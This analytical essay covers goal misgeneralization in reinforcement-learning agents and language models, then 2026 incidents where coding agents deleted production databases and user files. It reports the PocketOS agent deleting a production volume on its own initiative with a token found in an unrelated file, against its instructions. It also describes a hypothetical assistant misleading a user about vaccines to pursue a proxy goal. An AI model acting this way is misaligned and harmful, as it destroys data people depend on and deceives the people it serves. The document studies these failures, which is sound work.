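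Friedl and colleagues prove the following lemma. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that acts optimally for U throughout S. If S is ambiguous between U and V, and V diverges substantially from U, then the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes by pursuing V outside S.

The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for V in every condition. Because of the ambiguity, this agent also acts optimally for U throughout S, so the training method may produce it. In the condition where the goals diverge, it still pursues V skilfully but does very badly at U.

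The lemma shows only that misgeneralization may happen. It assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over others that do equally well in training. Real training methods do favour some of these agents, as Brown and Young's results show, and they could favour agents with the intended goal. A designer who relies on this needs some reason other than the training reward to expect it.

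Removing the ambiguity doesn't guarantee success either. When the cheese could be in several places near the corner, going to the corner was no longer the best policy, but the agents still used the corner as a proxy. The lemma concerns agents that act optimally in training, but real agents often learn a policy that is only good enough.

Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study whether training can make an AI system honest. In one of their examples, a system learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer rewards it for right answers. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would miss some subtle bugs later. A system that says whether the code is correct then earns the same reward in training as one that says what the engineer would conclude. If the training method doesn't favor either, it may produce the second kind, which would tell the engineer that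 code is correct when it has a bug the engineer would miss. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, some wrong answers are rewarded, and the best-scoring system repeats those mistakes.

### Language models

Shah and colleagues' language-model example uses prompting rather than reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt containing ten short dialogues. In each one, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, and the computer asks for both values before answering. Given new expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions. But when an expression had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, even though the instructions in the prompt said that the computer gives the answer once it knows all the values.

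This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but one could also say that Gopher was copying the form of the examples. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between these descriptions, since it concerns only behaviour. But describing the behaviour in terms of a goal is less informative here than in CoinRun, where the agent got past varied obstacles to reach the end of the level.

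Their other example was InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though OpenAI had trained it on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Most of its training questions were innocent, so it may have learned to give informative answers whether or not they were harmful. However, OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too. In that case the reward was wrong, and the shoplifting advice isn't goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues list it only as a possible case.

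Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before multiple-choice questions and trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. After this stage, the model responded as each character about half the time.

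The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A, but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The model still had the knowledge it needed, since it could answer the same questions when they were labelled A. Training on B had the reverse effect, and larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

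This shows that rewarding good behaviour in one setting can strengthen a policy that behaves badly in another. But the researchers had planted both policies in the model, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training creates them. Barzdukas and colleagues say their models may not closely resemble natural failures.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow topic makes it behave badly in many others. Both involve unintended effects outside the training situations. But in emergent misalignment, the narrow training often teaches bad behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, rather than rewarding the intended goal. A model can also behave badly in many ways without pursuing any single goal.

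The evidence is thinner for language models than for games partly because games are easier to control. A researcher can move the coin, leave everything else the same, and measure how well the agent achieves the suspected proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used this measure to confirm that its agents were still skilful when they earned little reward. Language models train on vast amounts of text and often on inconsistent human ratings, so it is hard to tell what the training rewarded or which features never varied. Shah and colleagues suggested estimating what fraction of such fixed features cause goal misgeneralization when they change. The language-model experiments described here don't provide that estimate, because their designers chose the feature that would cause the failure.

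## Whether a misgeneralized goal is a false assumption about the environment

The CoinRun agent gets the coin reliably only if the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, and it runs right whether or not the coin is there. By the working definition of an assumption, the agent is therefore assuming that the coin is at that end. So perhaps goal misgeneralization is what happens when a background assumption fails. The argument has four steps:

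1. In training, some condition C always held, such as "the coin is at the end".
2. Because of C, the intended goal and the proxy goal called for the same behaviour.
3. The policy the agent learned serves the intended goal only where C holds.
4. So the agent fails in the same way as a plan whose background assumption is false.

If the argument is right, remedies for unstated assumptions, such as checking them before acting, might also work for misgeneralized goals.

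### Testing the steps

C only has to hold often enough that an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses little reward. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, the agents trained on short games sometimes got reward from eating apples but never from a shield. Shah and colleagues point out that this was enough information to tell the two goals apart. But monsters were nearly always present, so an agent that valued shields too much still did well.

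C can also be a fact about the agent itself, such as its lack of skill. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent is so clumsy that about ten trees are usually standing, and getting better at chopping always earns it more reward. It therefore needs the same improvements whether its goal is to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. Once the agent is skilled, C no longer holds. It usually cuts down every tree and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to hold back.

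It is also too strong to claim that the policy works "only" where C holds, and safer to claim that it succeeds more often there. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the upper right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time.

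With these repairs the conclusion follows, but mainly because the working definition is so easy to satisfy. Under that definition, success is relative to a goal, which here is the designers' goal. If the goal is instead to reach the end of the level, the CoinRun agent assumes nothing about the coin, because it reaches the end wherever the coin is.

### Whose assumption it is

Suppose your neighbour walks to the gate every morning and brings back your post, and you come to rely on this. The neighbour actually goes there to smoke, and picks up the post because the letterbox is next to the gate. If you move the letterbox to the back door, the post stays in it. You falsely believed that the neighbour went to the gate to fetch your post, but the neighbour had no false belief about the letterbox.

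The main objection to the argument is that a CoinRun agent that wants to reach the end of the level isn't mistaken about where the coin is. The designers were mistaken, because they assumed that an agent that earned full reward in training would also go for the coin outside training. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) gives a similar account of badly chosen rewards. People choose a reward function based on their beliefs about the agent and how it will respond, and the reward can be wrong because those beliefs are false. In CoinRun the reward was right, but the designers still relied on a belief about what the agent would learn from it.

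A training process has no expectations. One could say that it assumed C, since it selected a policy that works only under C, but this would mean only that C never varied in training.

The remedy depends on whether the mistake is in the agent's predictions or in its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans by predicting the results of actions and scoring those results, and it learns how to do both. Correcting wrong predictions makes the policy more competent, but if the scores are wrong, better predictions can make things worse because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

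Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. It learned the goal of arranging meetings in restaurants rather than wherever Alice prefers. During the pandemic, it still tries to book a table, and it misleads her about vaccines to get her to agree. More information about Alice's wishes would not help, because the assistant already knows that she would rather have a video call.

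### The change-of-course test

One way to tell whether an agent is wrong about where the coin is or has a different goal is to show it that the coin isn't at the end of the level. An agent that wants the coin will turn back for it, while one that wants to reach the end will keep running.

The test is fair only if the evidence reaches the agent and the agent has a better option. Any change in behavior must also come without further training, because training can alter an agent's goal as well as its expectations. The tree-chopping agent eventually changed course, but that doesn't show that its goal had been to chop sustainably all along.

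CoinRun isn't a fair test, because the network may hardly register coins. The agent ran past coins in plain view, but seeing one didn't discernibly change the critic's estimate of future reward.

The maze provides better evidence on this question. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the middle of the mouse's network that track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The cheese's position therefore affects the mouse's decisions, yet the mouse often passes the cheese by. That counts against the idea that the mouse goes to the corner because it mistakenly expects to find the cheese there.

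The agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order is a harder case. It kept following a partner that visited them in the wrong order, although its observations included the penalties it was receiving. By the test, it seems to have a different goal. One reply is that the agent's network was frozen after training, so it may have been unable to learn from anything it observed.

The simplest version of this reply fails because a network with fixed weights can still take in new information. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent as having fixed weights and a memory that can store the order its partner shows it. Two directions around the spheres were always equally rewarding, and in 1,000 trials every circuit the agent completed followed the direction its partner had shown.

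The main agent may not have learned to treat its own reward as evidence. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained another agent only in small, flat worlds with four spheres, and this one did learn to. It tried different orders, used the rewards to find the right one, and no longer needed a partner. The main agent trained in larger, more difficult worlds and couldn't solve the task alone, so it may have followed the bad partner because it had no better option. With five spheres, a random order is right only one time in twelve.

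In one game, however, the agent had a better option than following its partner. The partner led it correctly for the first half and then started visiting the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent kept following. In another game, the partner disappeared halfway through and the agent continued in the correct order from memory, so it could have done the same with the bad partner.

Another game favours the view that the agent was mistaken. The partner showed a wrong order and then left, and the agent kept repeating that order alone. It would have had no reason to do this if it had only wanted to stay close to its partner. It may have believed the order was correct, or its goal may have been to copy what it had seen.

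The agent fails the test, so if it is mistaken, the available evidence could not correct it. But this doesn't prove that it has a different goal, because an agent that was certain its partners were always right would behave the same way. Such an agent gives zero probability to a partner being wrong, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Bhoopchand and colleagues note that the agent had met only near-perfect partners in training, so it had no reason to learn to doubt one.

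### Why behaviour doesn't settle the matter

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even if we knew exactly what someone would do in every situation, we couldn't work out what they want unless we also assumed something about how they make decisions. They divide a person's policy π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

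For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. To prove this, one only has to choose the planner that follows π whatever the reward is. Applied to the CoinRun agent, the result means that all these descriptions fit its behaviour:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| To reach the right-hand end | It does whatever gets it there |
| To get the coin | It acts as if the coin were always at the right-hand end |
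| To avoid the right-hand end | It always does the worst thing for its own goal |
| Nothing | It runs right regardless |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of goal and planner that fits an agent's policy doesn't help identify its goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. A pair with an empty goal and a planner that follows the policy regardless is barely more complex than the policy, so it is among the simplest. A pair with the opposite goal is also about as simple as the sensible pair, since an agent that minimizes −R acts exactly like one that maximizes R. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable".

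To rule out the absurd descriptions, we need assumptions that observation alone doesn't supply. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. For example, if someone walks to the fridge, we don't suppose they are trying to avoid it and failing.

The change-of-course test depends on the assumption that a mistaken agent drops its false belief when it meets clear evidence. If we allow beliefs that no evidence can shift, we can describe every misgeneralized goal as a false belief. But then the description doesn't help us predict what the agent will do next or work out how to correct it.

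If a policy has separate parts for predicting and scoring, one can inspect them to see which is wrong. But most trained policies, including the CoinRun agent, are a single network without that division. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that researchers often know neither the goals nor the beliefs of the systems they study, and that there may be no fact about which description is right. That seems likely for the CoinRun agent. There is still a fact about whether the agent would respond to evidence that C has failed, and a designer needs to know it.

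### When the goal depends on the situation

The argument so far is about an agent with one goal and one assumption. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice among these was often inexplicable. They suggest that small features of the environment act like an instruction that determines which goal an agent pursues, and they call this implicit goal conditioning.

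Mini and colleagues' mouse behaves in this way. They used three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. These predictions were correct in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork still mattered after they controlled for the number of steps. It shouldn't matter to a mouse that plans a route, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese activates the goal of going to it.

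The mouse therefore doesn't simply assume that the cheese is in the corner. We could say it assumes the cheese is near either the corner or the fork, but we could choose that description only after measuring what the mouse does, so it summarises the behaviour without explaining it.

A designer can also write the same dependence into the goal. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post, lists several goals that would have worked about equally well in the short monster games. One is to collect shields and apples. Another is to collect apples, and to collect shields while there are monsters. An agent with the first goal seems to assume that there will always be monsters. An agent with the second doesn't need that assumption, because the condition is part of its goal.

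### Means learned as ends

The assumption account works best where the proxy goal was originally a means to the intended one. In the keys-and-chests game, another key is useful only while the agent has fewer keys than there are unopened chests. An agent that values keys for their own sake keeps collecting them after it has enough for every chest, and so acts as though chests were always plentiful.

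*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that suggests how to check for this. An agent intends an outcome of its action if it would find another action just as good, provided that action also guaranteed the outcome. Suppose the game had a lever that opened every chest, and the agent knew this. An agent that collects keys only to open chests would be content to pull the lever and leave the keys alone, while an agent that values the keys themselves would still want them.

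Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm even a slight confusion of this kind can do. One can picture their three-state example as a robot with a boat. The robot waits at a dock, where a parcel has a 1% chance of arriving at each step. When one arrives, the robot loads it. It can then stay in the loaded boat, for a reward of −1 per step, or deliver the parcel, for a reward of 103, and go back to waiting.

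A robot that always delivers waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step in the loaded boat and one delivering. It earns 103 − 1 = 102 over 102 steps, or 1 per step, which is the best possible.

The value of a state is different from its reward. It includes everything the robot can expect to earn later if it acts in the best way from then on. A loaded boat costs 1, but it has a high value because a delivery comes next. Suppose the designers give the robot a proxy reward that is 95% true reward and 5% value:

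| | True reward | Value, compared with waiting | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loaded boat | −1 | 100 | 4.05 |
| Delivery | 103 | 102 | 102.95 |

Under the proxy reward, delivering every parcel earns (4.05 + 102.95) / 102, or about 1.05 per step, while staying in the loaded boat earns 4.05 per step. So the robot that earns the most proxy reward loads one parcel and never delivers it. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, mixing in just over 2% of value is enough to produce this behavior.

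Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make the environment so sensitive. The agent can't often visit the high-reward state, and it can stay indefinitely in another state that is valuable but unrewarding. They prove the result only for their small example but expect it to hold more widely.

Such a mixture can easily arise when a system learns a reward from people's choices. Someone may prefer a loaded boat to an empty one because of the delivery it will make, but common methods treat the choice as evidence that a loaded boat is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people look ahead in this way and compare only single steps, the method learns the value of each state instead of the reward. If people compare longer sequences of steps, it learns a mixture of the two. They cite an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from such a reward. It had to use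 a ladder to reach a key, but stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

The loaded boat is worth 100 only if two conditions hold. The first is that the robot can deliver the parcel across the river. If the landing stage on the far side washed away, it couldn't, and a loaded boat would be worth less than an empty one, but the proxy reward would still be 4.05. The second is that the robot will deliver the parcel once it has loaded it. In the example, nothing about the river changes, but the robot makes the second condition false by staying where it is. The assumption is in the reward the designers gave the robot, and the robot needn't have any false belief.

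The reward is also wrongly specified in this case, unlike in keys and chests, where the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. The same confusion of means and ends can be built into the reward or develop in the agent as it learns.

A language model can carry over such a confusion from earlier training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in small grid worlds. The agent succeeded every time it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, but keys also influenced where it went in worlds where they had no use. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its prompt didn't fully override this association.

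### Armstrong's common root

Stuart Armstrong argues that goal misgeneralization and wrongly specified rewards are two versions of the same problem. In both, the designers fail to communicate their implicit understanding of the goal to the AI. The CoinRun designers knew they wanted the coin, but the training levels didn't show the difference between getting it and reaching the end. If they had rewarded reaching the end, they would have communicated the wrong goal. Armstrong allows that inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal that its training rewards, may be an exception, but he doubts that it is independent of the rest.

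The boat robot and the key collector support Armstrong's view, since they have similar faults for different reasons. Armstrong's view also attributes the assumption to the designers, as the neighbour example suggests it should.

But the two problems need different remedies. Training in more varied situations can help when the reward is correct but fits several goals, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels. If the reward itself is wrong, more practice makes the agent better at earning the wrong reward, so the boat robot would only learn to sit still more reliably. *CoinRun* (2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, also relies on this distinction, since its definition of goal misgeneralization starts from the true reward.

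Armstrong's view also leaves out the learner. Brown and Young found that an agent's earlier training affects what it later pursues. Poor communication explains why an agent could end up with a wrong goal, but not which wrong goal.

### What the account adds to correlated features

*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied Shah and colleagues' paper, gives the ordinary explanation of goal misgeneralization. The system learns a goal that correlated with the intended one in training, and the correlation fails in some new situations. This explanation doesn't involve assumptions, and for CoinRun, adding them contributes little. The assumption that the coin is always at the end just restates the correlation, so it fails when the correlation does. Under either explanation, the remedy is to move the coin during training.

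The assumption account also can't predict which proxy goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young's model predicts this fairly well without using the idea of an assumption. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports on over 1,000 agents trained to find out why the mouse in Langosco and colleagues' maze preferred a yellow gem to a red line. It traces the preference to how the agents detect the goal object, an explanation that doesn't need the idea of an assumption either.

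The account predicts that, among agents with the same fault in their behaviour, those that are mistaken will change course when given evidence and those with a different goal won't. The correlation explanation makes no such prediction, because it concerns only how the fault arose. However, someone still has to test an agent to find out which kind it is.

It also helps more in predicting when pursuing a means as an end will cause trouble. The agent should go wrong when the means stops being useful, even if every object looks the same. One could test this in the keys-and-chests game by keeping the number of keys fixed and varying the number of chests. Collecting every key should be harmless while chests are plentiful and become wasteful once there are more keys than chests. A designer can work out this condition in advance by asking what makes a key useful, without listing everything that stayed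 constant in training.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that the game experiments tell us much about advanced systems, because many of the experiments use very simple agents, and any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. This is a fair warning against generalizing from CoinRun, but a system that can explain a mistake may still make it. Shah and colleagues' imagined assistant made its mistake even though it could have explained that Alice wanted a video call.

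Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models can take in evidence about their situation as text and act on it without further training. If a model goes wrong because of a false assumption, a sentence in its prompt may be enough to correct it. If the model still heads for the useless key after reading that the key does nothing, a false assumption about the key probably wasn't the cause.

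## Failed assumptions in language-model agents

Programmers now let language-model agents run commands on computers that hold data other people depend on. Several accidents in 2026 involved an assumption the agent had not checked. Most of the reports come from the people who lost data, and nearly all concern deletions, because smaller errors, such as a slightly wrong sales total, seldom make the news.

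Many of these accidents involve two copies of a system: the production copy, which customers use, and a staging or test copy, where programmers try out changes and mistakes should do no harm.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment when it found login credentials that didn't match. On its own initiative, it decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent's command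 took nine seconds to delete the production database and, apparently, its backups.

Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive. Asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

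Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that the latest usable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered all the data. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to one environment. According to Abdelwahab, tokens with that limit existed, but the product made it easy to create one with the widest access.

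Crane and Railway also relied on unstated conditions. Crane had assumed that a token made for domains could change only domains. Railway's programming interface carried out deletions immediately, which suited scripts if the people who wrote them knew what they were deleting, but users of Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the same deletion. Railway has since added that delay to the programming interface.

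### A live database used as a scratch copy

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a similar loss on 28 July. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the agent had permission to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a "shadow database", a scratch copy in which Prisma replays the project's past changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address. As *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains, Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma therefore wiped all 22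 tables and began rebuilding them from a folder of past changes. The folder was out of date and had no record of two of the tables, so those two were not recreated.

A few minutes later, the agent interrupted its routine progress reports to say that it had to check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

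The command would have been harmless if the database had been a scratch copy. The problem was foreseeable, since Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the live and shadow databases. Madden, who writes for Prisma, describes another case in which an agent was asked to change one field and ended up dropping 87 tables. A settings file pointed at the production database, and the tool didn't check for that.

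### Folders that led somewhere else

In September, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy some files from software that analyses historical stock option prices, then fix and test the copies without changing the originals. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of the eleven repair tasks went smoothly. In the last, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, called the mirror.

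The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but lead to other places on the disk, in this case the developer's working files. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written its own cleanup script, which did not detect these links. The script followed them and deleted about 55,550 files. It was supposed to delete about 7,300 of these, but the other 48,218 were the developer's.

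The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The deletion had also damaged the project's repository in Git, a program that keeps past versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The Reddit post behind these reports is no longer online, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes, so the details are hard to check.

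*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports a loss that may have a similar cause. A user had redirected Downloads and several other folders from drive C to drive D, then asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to move some source code to D, and lost about 240 gigabytes of files. The redirection may have misled the agent, since a path on one drive now led to files on the other.

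### Which classical problem each incident resembles

| Incident | What the agent took for granted | Nearest classical problem |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleting the volume would affect only staging | Ramification, if the environments shared the volume |
| Live database as scratch copy | The database was disposable | Qualification |
| Live database as scratch copy | The folder of past changes was up to date | Frame |
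| Junctions | Emptying the mirror would affect only the mirror | Ramification |

The junctions are the clearest case. The script removed the intended files but also indirectly removed others elsewhere, much as Dennett's robot pulled out the bomb along with the wagon.

The PocketOS case is harder to classify. Abdelwahab calls the volume a production volume. If that volume had no connection to staging, the agent had the wrong volume. None of the three classical problems covers that mistake, because classical planning normally takes as given which object each name refers to. An agent working through addresses, paths and identification numbers can't rely on this. The apparent loss of the backups would count as a ramification whether or not staging was involved.

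The July case could be classified as a qualification or a ramification, depending on how the action is described. If the action is "rebuild the scratch database", the fact that the database was live is a qualification, but if it is "compare two versions", the erasure is a ramification. The same difficulty arose with the potato in the tailpipe.

In every case the command ran, so checking that it had run would not have revealed the problem. The failures were still visible, and in July and September the agent itself noticed the damage and reported it within minutes, but a visible failure is much less useful when the first sign of it is a loss that the agent can't undo.

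### How often agents fail through false assumptions

A few incidents don't show how often such failures happen. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied why agents fail more often as tasks get longer in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight.

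The researchers started from tasks that an agent could already do, then made them longer by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They ran agents based on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks, and 1,995 of the 3,132 attempts failed. With robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and finally 7% on the longest. These models are well behind today's best, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents, though current agents may still make the same kinds of error.

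A language model sorted the failures into seven classes. To check its sorting, the researchers labelled 40 failures by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.61 between two people and 0.84 between the model and a person.

| Type of task | Success rate | Planning errors, as a share of failures | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | 74.9% | environment 11.3%, memory 6.2% |
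| Operating system | 40.3% | 36.7% | instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory 15.1% |
| Databases | 36.9% | 79.3% | false assumption 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 42.2% | 94.9% | all small |

The class "false assumption" covers cases where the agent treats something as generally true without checking it. One agent wrote queries as if every table had a `created_at` column. Another saw "126 records found" on a page of product reports and gave 126 as the number of reviews.

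False assumptions account for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. Together with the two classes for memory problems, they account for 20.8% and 6.6%, but memory limits alone account for 18.3% and 2.2%. The figures for the two models imply that the three classes make up about 15% of all failures, but the paper's main text gives 27.5%.

Wang and colleagues put some failures of background assumptions, in the sense used here, in other classes. Their "environment" class includes an agent that keeps using an old description of a database after someone has renamed the columns, which is a failure of persistence, and an agent that carries on as though a command had worked after the system refused it permission. This class makes up about 14% of all failures in the paper, but it also covers pop-ups, slow pages and grippers that drop things, so not all of it should count as failed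 assumptions. The larger class of planning errors may include some false assumptions too. The study therefore shows that few failures were labelled as unfounded general beliefs, but it can't be used to work out the share that involved an unchecked condition.

### Why early assumptions go unrevisited

Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent on a long task commits early to unstated assumptions and reuses them at each step. It tends to read later results as confirmation when it should treat them as a reason to check. Its reasoning stays consistent with its assumptions, but the assumptions don't match the real world. The files and tables it produces make this worse, because the agent treats them as correct in later steps. For example, if an early table wrongly includes deleted records, every total computed from it will be too high.

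In one illustration, an agent is reorganising files while a cloud service renames and moves the same folders. The agent starts getting "file not found" errors but takes them for temporary glitches. It keeps working from the old folder layout and puts files in the wrong places. Here the agent did receive evidence against its assumption that nothing else was changing the folders, but it explained the errors in a way that let it keep that assumption.

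An agent can also misread a result at the first step. In one recorded attempt, an agent saved a list of files to `file_list.txt`, so nothing appeared on the screen. The agent concluded that there were no files and answered 0. An empty screen often means that a search found nothing, so the assumption was a reasonable default, but it was wrong here. Opening the file would have corrected the mistake.

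The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it as part of their definition of the class and didn't test it. Their counts give it little direct support, since the class for small errors that build up over time accounts for just 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks. The labelling may explain the low figure, because an error that began as a bad plan and then spread could easily be counted as a planning error. A direct test would introduce the same false belief early in short and long tasks and measure how often the agent abandons it when given the same contrary evidence.

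### Losing track of blocks and crates

In the small artificial worlds that Wu and Liu used, language models made a typical kind of error for each of the three classical problems. For the qualification problem, they invented or overlooked preconditions. The errors for the other two were:

- **Frame problem.** After an action, a model sometimes changed facts about objects that the action hadn't touched, or failed to update the objects that it had.
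- **Ramification problem.** After someone moves a block from the top of another block to the table, both blocks are clear. A model might record this for the block that moved and miss it for the one underneath.

The match is weakest for the qualification problem, because these prompts listed every precondition and the models misapplied the list. Wu and Liu don't say how many errors were of each kind. Some errors fit none of the three kinds, as when a model correctly recorded that a crate was on a pallet but still described the pallet as clear.

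Their method, ProRAC, has the model handle one action at a time. For each action, a separate request gives the model the current state and the rules, and the model checks the preconditions and writes out the complete new state. It answers the question only after the last action. In one of the worlds, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about effects from 45.5% to 91.3%, while giving it two worked examples without separating the actions raised accuracy only to 52.2%. Many of the errors therefore probably came from failing to track the state over several steps, since the model could apply the same rules one action at a time.

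Writing everything down didn't always help. In another world, the smaller GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 84.6% to 59.6% on the same type of question. GPT-4o also got worse at tracking the full state in a world whose description lists every connection between locations. The method helps only if the model can copy everything accurately, and a company's file system is far too large to copy out after every command.

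### Pressing on regardless

Some agents go ahead even when there are signs that they shouldn't. *Just Do It!?* (2025) calls this blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or reliable. The paper tests for it in computer-use agents, which operate a computer much as a person does, using a benchmark of 90 tasks called BLIND-ACT. All nine leading models tested showed the tendency at consistently high rates. Smaller models seemed safer, but only because they were less able to carry out the task. Prompts that told the agents to consider the context or reflect on their actions helped only a little.

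The paper identifies three habits behind this: acting before thinking, acting in ways that don't match the agent's own reasoning, and putting the user's request above everything else. Only the first is clearly a matter of background assumptions. An agent that mentions a problem in its reasoning and then ignores it in its next action has already stated the condition, so giving it a longer list of preconditions might change nothing.

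### Carelessness and permissions

Giving the agents more access than the work required explains much of the damage. In July, the developer had given the agent write access to the live database. At PocketOS, if the token really was limited to domains, the deletion would have failed with an error, and the agent would have had to stop or find another way. But permissions only determine what an agent is able to destroy, and don't explain why an agent asked to work on staging would delete a production database.

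Some accidents look like simple slips. The CyberSec Guru describes how Claude Code, asked to clear an application's cache, wiped other data because of a quoting error, a mistake in the punctuation that marks where a file name begins and ends. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and later called the error a typo. An agent that mistypes a command may have had only true beliefs about the computer. The line between a slip and a false assumption isn't always sharp, since leaving out quotation marks often does no harm unless a file name contains a space.

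One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the action would have been sensible if the agent's assumption had been true. At PocketOS, it probably wouldn't have been. Even if the volume had contained only staging data, nobody had asked the agent to delete it, and the agent had searched an unrelated file for a way to do so. Its instructions also prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, although the examples given were about Git. The false assumption made the consequences much worse, but the agent was overstepping its task anyway. This incident fits the administrator's complaint best.

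In July the answer is yes, since `prisma migrate diff` is a normal command to run against a scratch database. It is still fair to call the agent careless, because the documentation contained the relevant warning. The two descriptions are compatible, because calling an agent careless means that it should have checked some condition, and that condition still has to be identified.

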